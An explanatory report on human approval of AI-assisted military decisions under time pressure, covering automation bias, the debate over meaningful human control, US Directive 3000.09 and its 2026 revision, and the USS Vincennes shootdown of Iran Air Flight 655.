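# Human approval, drills and fact-checking in AI-assisted military decisions under time pressure

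## What it means to have a human in or on the loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. In weapons, AI software steers, aims or fires. In AI decision-support systems, used mostly in headquarters, it finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. Officials tend to give the same assurance about both, that a human stays "in the loop" or at least "on the loop". The loop is a repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, processes it, acts, and takes in the results. Engineers used the phrase long before modern AI. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with and without a human in the loop.

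The assurance of human control is hardest to keep when time is short. A gunner defending a base against rockets has seconds to decide, and an officer working through a list of proposed targets may have minutes. Either can be present and give approval without having had a real chance to refuse.

### The three categories

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the categories similarly for robotic weapons, and writers still cite it.

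Remotely piloted drones are the standard example of a weapon with a human in the loop. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) notes that these drones have little automation and that a person controls every use of their weapons. It also counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that a human only supervises, because attacks come too fast for a person to respond to each one. One such system is the Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups it with the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot batteries as weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage without a human trigger-pull for each shot. With a mine, the human is out of the loop, because a simple switch triggers it once someone has armed it.

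Examples from command systems are less clear-cut. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch order to whatever the president learns before giving it. The clearest example of a human on the loop is a goal that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, described to a Senate committee in February 2020. He said his systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, with machines doing what they could and bringing people the decisions that ethically required a human.

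*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists filtering and flagging information among the basic functions of decision-support software. If a program sorts a day of drone footage and passes on one clip in a hundred, an analyst may study that clip carefully, but nobody looks at the other ninety-nine.

### Why the labels fit weapons better than software

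For a weapon, the labels most obviously apply to the shot, but whether a human is in the loop still depends on where one draws it. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that calculates its own course to the target. The human is out of the loop if it covers only that calculation, but in it if it includes the pilot's decision to release the missile. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task.

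Only a few tasks matter for a missile, but many more do for decision-support software. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting the objectives, developing target lists and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision-support software can work across several. The software's tasks also differ in kind. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), for example, treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets.

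Three programs that the US Army tested together in 2020 illustrate the difficulty. According to DiNapoli, TITAN compiles and enriches data from many sources, Prometheus uses that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs the targets with weapons. A commander who approved every resulting strike would be in the loop by any definition, but she would be approving a location, a threat label and a choice of weapon that software had produced. Her screen might show nothing of what the software had ranked lower or left out.

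Some analysts respond by extending the word "weapon" to cover software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is part of the weapon system and should be regulated as such. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support software, because a false identification by a weapon can kill directly, whereas one by the software does harm only if a person acts on it. They also warn that the person may become a passive approver, in which case the extra step protects very little. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect the boundary to shift further as agentic AI, software that pursues multi-step tasks with some independence, moves from analysing towards directing.

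### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a civilian truck as a launcher and the officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a school beside the aim point that is missing from the file. A final approval step gives someone a chance to catch the first kind, but it does little against the second because the approver cannot see from the file what was left out.

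*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why hurry makes the bias worse. People first reach an answer through fast, automatic thinking, and they need time to overturn it through slower analysis. They build the best story they can from what they can see and give little weight to what they cannot. An operator can readily see a target list but has to work to find the reasons against an entry on it. The machine's suggestion also serves as an anchor, which pulls later estimates towards it.

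The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn uses this example to argue against the assumption that more human control is always safer. The argument is strong for catapult launches, because pilots repeat them under known conditions and can tell within moments whether they succeeded, but neither is true of judging who is inside a building.

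The same person can show both failings. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on selective adherence, in which people accept a system's advice when it confirms what they already believed. Researchers need experiments to measure how often any of this happens, since the definitions only establish what to count.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats wanted a standard that would separate real control from mere presence, and they settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". Under this standard, the person deciding must have the information, time and authority to change the outcome. DiNapoli traces its use as an international principle to a briefing paper that the campaign group Article 36 wrote for a 2014 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. A person can be in the loop without controlling anything, like someone the paper described who presses a fire button every time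 a light comes on, knowing nothing else.

States have never agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control". DiNapoli compares four proposals. Those from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, all require some ability to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, calls for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. The United States has repeatedly rejected the term, and its policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this standard does not require a human in the loop.

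DiNapoli wants the United States to adopt a looser form of meaningful human control, in which a human must be able to understand and shape the system's outcomes. Designers and testers can supply part of that control before anyone uses the system, and less human involvement at one stage calls for more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but takes the hand of a neighbour's child. He also rejects the claim that people lose control once machines process more data than a human can check, comparing the human to a conductor, who does not have to play every instrument.

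This is partly right, particularly for decision-support software, where so much happens before the approval. But Amoroso and colleagues point out that a good accuracy rate in testing does not let anyone predict how the system will behave in a particular case. The conductor, by contrast, can hear when a particular note is wrong. DiNapoli's supervisor of a drone swarm can correct the next action when the results come in, which is useful but too late for anyone the last action hit. The Red Cross has also doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

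### What an approver needs

Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended meaningful human control" for decision-support software. It requires that decision-makers be able to assess whether the software's description of the situation is true, form a considered judgment about its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on that recommendation, and filter the software's output. In practice, an approver needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse in order to do this.

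The information given to the human has to include something other than the machine's own conclusion. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A staff member catches the error by reviewing the video and seeing that he has no weapon. Without the video, and with just the word "threat" and a confidence score, that person could only agree or guess.

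Competence means knowing how the system behaves and where it fails. It does not require reading the code; DiNapoli remarks that a mortarman need not understand Newtonian physics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training on a system's capabilities and limitations, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Training cannot fully make up for a badly designed screen. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in August 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew, citing failings that included poor knowledge of the ship's systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

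Operators can find it hard to refuse a system's recommendation even when procedure gives them the authority to do so. Amoroso and colleagues borrow an argument about personal risk from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An operator who wrongly overrides the system will be blamed and will probably suffer career damage, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. The pressure to accept grows when operators see their superiors approve recommendations without much checking. Under these incentives, a commander can infer very little about the quality of the recommendations from a low refusal rate.

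Time pressure limits what a human in or on the loop can do. The C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can have an operator who authorises it to engage. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that this involvement "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is that limited. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts more generally that being on the loop lets anyone pause, reflect, question and stop the machine.

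### Time pressure from the threat and from the organisation

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the threat itself sets the deadline, as with an incoming rocket or missile, whose flight time headquarters cannot extend. They give the example of nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact. An organisation induces scarcity when it asks for more decisions in the same number of hours. For this they cite press reports on Israeli target lists for Gaza, in which unnamed officers described pressure from superiors to keep up with the machine's output.

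When an attack imposes the time pressure, there are few ways to relieve it in the moment, so people have to exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they decide where the system may operate, what it may engage and when someone must switch it off. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that detecting threats sooner with faster software would give people more time to think. Even a highly accurate detector can raise a rare false alarm or make mistakes that no human observer would make, and its reasoning is often opaque. With nuclear weapons at stake, somebody has to check its output, and the checking may use up the minutes that the software saved.

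Created pressure comes from policy, so commanders can change it. They will often reply that the enemy sets the tempo. That is sometimes true, since a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but it is much less plausible for a fixed building on a planned target list. DiNapoli answers the more general appeal to competition by arguing that the same logic would justify abandoning any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

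### The time budget

Simple arithmetic shows how much attention an organisation has made possible. The time budget is the number of minutes available for each decision:

minutes per item = reviewers × hours × 60 / items

In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts must check 1,000 proposed targets in a day. Together they have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 reviewer-hours, or about 42 reviewers on the same shifts.

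The 7.2 minutes is a maximum. If meals, briefings and handovers take two hours of every shift, the figure drops to 6 minutes. If two people must check each target independently, it halves. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload deplete, so a reviewer has less of it for a file in the eleventh hour of a shift than in the first. Sorting the targets by difficulty helps only partly. Full 30-minute checks for the 200 hardest would use 6,000 minutes and leave 90 seconds for each of the other 800, and a person or program would first have to identify the hardest 200.

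Because the pressure in this example comes from the organisation, the commander can find 32 more qualified reviewers, cut the day's list to the 240 targets that ten people can check properly, or spread the thousand targets over a little more than four days. If he does none of these, he has accepted a shorter check of each target, even if the written procedure requires a full one.

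## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its revision

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense. It does not specify how many minutes a commander needs for a decision. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. In its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon called the core of the directive unchanged.

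The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made.

### Three classes of weapon

The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

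The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. The label fits semi-autonomous weapons least well, because their operator may select a whole formation of tanks and need not approve each shot. Software can then track the tanks, rank them and time the shots. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

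Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

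Some weapons could belong to either class, depending on how crews use them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. The drone can fly a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. Such a drone stays semi-autonomous partly because of the procedure its crew follows, and an army under pressure can change a procedure much faster than a design. The directive guards against this by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that would need senior approval until they have it.

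### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the first decision. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. They must also verify that it will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the targets or the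 operating environment requires a new review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this process. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. The third is similar weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The fourth is autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The last three exemptions apply only to weapons used against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as an incoming missile.

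The senior review therefore does not cover the weapons whose operators have the least time to think. This exemption is defensible because a base under rocket fire needs its guns to work, armed forces have long experience with such systems, and a gun that can engage only equipment poses less danger to civilians than one that targets people. But the exemption depends on the operator being able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the engagement is over before anyone can react, the weapon arguably fails the directive's own definition of "operator-supervised" and should go to the senior officials. The former C-RAM operator described this problem when he said his involvement was near the limits of human reaction. The directive specifies no number of seconds and no method for measuring whether an operator could have intervened in time.

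In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the directive's testing and training requirements still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

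### Testing, screens and training

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those that are exempt from the senior review. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. For a weapon with AI, the tests must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Once a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for further tests.

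The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, listing human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among its causes, alongside software mistakes, jamming and decoys. If a confusing display led a trained crew to fire at the wrong aircraft, that would therefore count as a failure of the weapon system as well as the crew. The directive aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and expressly rejects minimizing that risk by never firing.

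The directive therefore requires a display that trained operators can easily understand. It should, for example, make clear which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The display must also show the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing against such rules would have revealed the kind of fault that investigators found in the touch-screen steering of the *John S. McCain*, provided that the tests involved tired sailors in heavy traffic and were not only done in a quiet room.

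The services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures well enough to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. They must also review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

These requirements are sensible, but they concern what operators know more than what they do. An operator can pass an exam on a radar's known faults and still accept a false label when tired. The directive does not require anyone to measure how often trained crews catch the machine's mistakes. The closest requirement is a check before fielding, when senior officials verify that the controls, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate levels of human judgment. That check could justify a serious trial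 of the crew as well as the weapon, but it applies only to weapons that go through the senior review, which excludes the defensive guns and missiles with the shortest decision times.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

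The directive does not require a human "in the loop", and the phrase appears nowhere in its policy, review criteria or glossary. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and sets out how officials may approve them. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control, but means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

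Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea for two hours to attack enemy patrol boats. She knows how the weapon recognises a boat, has checked for fishing traffic and has set the limits of the area. Her decision could satisfy the directive even though nobody will approve the individual attacks. She makes all of her judgments before the weapon finds its first target, so the quality of her information about the next two hours is very important.

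The standard also applies mainly to a weapon's design. The Department of Defense requires that the weapon "allow" people to exercise judgment. Whether they had time to do so in a particular case falls under the department's other rules, which require them to use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

The public needs to know whether a person approves each attack. The official's statement would be true if the loop included the decision to switch the weapon on, but it would not give them that information. It would be true of any weapon that a person activates, and even someone who arms a mine would be in the loop.

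### Software that falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Decision-support software that ranks buildings for an air campaign therefore falls largely outside it, even if pilots bomb every building on the list.

This exclusion creates an odd boundary between software in a weapon and software elsewhere. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritising those already selected. If a missile launcher performs these functions with its own software, the directive's rules on testing, displays and training apply, because software built into a weapon counts as part of it. If a server at headquarters performs them and sends the launcher's crew a list, the rules probably do not apply, although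 the crew may have no more time or information than in the first case. The CSIS analysts mentioned earlier want to define the weapon system more broadly.

Agentic AI will blur the boundary further. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which such software proposes courses of action to commanders and can also take actions itself. Just Security also says autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon, which would make a policy built around individual weapons harder to apply.

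The rules that do cover headquarters software are less strict and lack the directive's system of senior approvals. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo.

### From the January memo to the October audit

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" force across all parts of the military. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic followed in February. According to Just Security, one issue was the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. US policy permits this use after review, and the dispute brought the directive's definitions into public debate.

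In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the process by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

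This is a planned move from in the loop to on the loop for targeting as a whole, much of which the directive does not regulate. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes future practice and the official was describing current practice. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical, so it is unclear how much the assurance covers.

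On 5 June President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask whether anyone had analysed the risks of rewriting the policy so quickly. He was concerned about military effectiveness as much as civilian safety. He wrote that a serious accident could lead a host country to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked how the revised directive would deal with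 targeting recommendations from decision-support software, and requested answers by 26 June.

According to NOTUS, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also restrict AI in nuclear decisions and domestic surveillance, write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share the results of safety tests with Congress. The rule on planning attacks would be the most important change for headquarters, because it would extend the directive's central phrase to planning, which the directive mostly does not cover. But the bill does not define that judgment, so an officer with 90 seconds for each file could still claim to have exercised it.

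On 14 October, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published its audit of how the Pentagon applies its responsible-AI tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the findings. The GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, out of more than 300 in development, with uses including identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

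Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more informative. The division that helps to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest, so project managers who want to follow the tenets may have trouble finding anyone to explain how. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction. A manager who ignores them therefore breaks no binding rule.

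### Where the revision and the bill stand

The 90-day period in NSPM-11 ended on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may still have written one. The law requires it to notify congressional committees, not the public, and it had already approved the April targeting doctrine without disclosing it. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 version is the only one outsiders can check against official statements.

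On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

The Senate's AI provisions have not become law. A vote to open debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic-controlled committees. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As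 NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still described support for the new command in the act as uncertain.

International talks have not produced a firmer standard. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of governmental experts since 2017. The forum works by consensus, and Just Security attributes its slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. Delegates were still debating draft text, including the definitions, in 2025. About 30 countries want a ban, which the United States does not support. It has instead promoted its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed the declaration a year later.

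### Can anyone test a flexible standard?

The United States chose the word "appropriate" deliberately. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

A flexible standard is attractive because it can in principle demand less of the sailor operating a ship's last-ditch gun and much more of the officer approving targets for a planned air strike. If a rule required a person to approve every shot, the gun would fail against a salvo of missiles. The same rule would add little to the air strike, where a person already approves the target but may do so after a glance. A flexible standard may also last longer. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology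 can be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who had the task of updating the directive under President Biden, said that the current version was written to adapt to new technologies.

The objection is that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a weapon meets the standard. Just Security observes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition. If a crew had eight seconds to decide and shot down the wrong aircraft, an investigator could not tell from the directive whether eight seconds was enough. The records of the senior review might help, but a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

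The objection is right about the directive as it stands, but the flexibility is not to blame. No single number suits every weapon, but reviewers could set one for each. They could record how many seconds the weapon's operator will normally have, what evidence the screen will show besides the machine's own conclusion, and how many false tracks trained crews caught in trials. The directive already takes this approach to the weapon's own behaviour, requiring each system to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions.

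Horowitz expects the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the revision contains, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role in decisions to use force. A law that required figures of this kind for each weapon would do more than one that repeated the word "appropriate". The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to publish the figures, because an enemy who knew a crew's reaction time could plan around it. It could still include them in the yearly reports on autonomous weapons that it must already send to the defence committees.

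## Aegis warship crews: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The investigations into two mistaken shootdowns by US Navy cruisers show how the crews used the time they had to judge a threat. On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The fighter's two crew members ejected and survived. Both cruisers used Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. On each ship the captain decided to fire, so there was a human in the loop.

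### What the crew of the *Vincennes* expected

The fullest account of the Vincennes case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the data that Aegis had recorded. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own comments. All three thought the captain, Will Rogers, had acted properly given what he had heard, but they disagreed about which errors mattered.

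The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, and revised rules then made clear that American captains did not have to wait to be shot at. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian operation over the 4 July weekend.

Recent experience also suggested that an approaching aircraft was more likely to be military than civilian. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. That count excluded airliners that the ships had not needed to challenge. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic control centre in Oman.

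### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, one of which had fired on its helicopter half an hour earlier. According to a less redacted copy of the US Department of Defense report, the ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" because the regional command's guidance applied that label to every track that originated in Iran, even without any sign of hostility. Crist later promised to have the guidance corrected.

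Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radio signals from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The *Vincennes* began broadcasting warnings at 06:49. About a minute later the identification supervisor, who had checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared, saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen shared by the captain and his senior officers. In the same minute one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked the fight.

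At 06:51 the officer in charge of air defence told the regional naval commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander, who had no live data to check the report against, agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. At about this time another officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, two sailors also concluded that it was a civilian flight. One of them recalled that they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

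Flight 655 reached the 20-mile mark at 06:52. Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. Over the next minute and a half, he heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, eight miles away at 13,500 feet.

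The tapes show how far the crew's picture had drifted from the data:

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Aegis record | Crew's reports and later recollections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet, climbing; Mode III only | Mode II, code 1100; possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet, climbing | Already descending |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet, climbing; 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending; 445 knots |

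### How long the captain had

Rogers could not use all seven minutes. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time Rogers was directing the fight against the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and his display showed the boats. Crist concluded that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Crowe estimated that Rogers made the decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

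Much of this pressure came from the threat itself. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and the aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute. Rogers gained a little under two minutes by letting it come from 20 miles to ten, at some risk to his ship. His air defence officer did not use that time to check the aircraft's altitude.

### How the two errors arose

The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's console checked for transponder replies at a set distance, which did not update as the selected aircraft moved. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds, so as it flew towards the ship, his console was still picking up replies from around Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have produced the reply. The weather that morning had also created a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far.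 The main Aegis computers, which match each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II signal from Flight 655.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who read out the aircraft's range and altitude over the voice circuit, gave correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began to report a descent, although his console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had mixed up the two readings, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. At that point the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers, so a falling range given without its unit could easily be mistaken for a falling altitude.

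Some of the testimony that the aircraft was descending was based on a real reading that the witness remembered as coming earlier than it did. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles. According to the tapes, it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

The error then entered the official account. The ship's report that evening still described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

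### Scenario fulfilment

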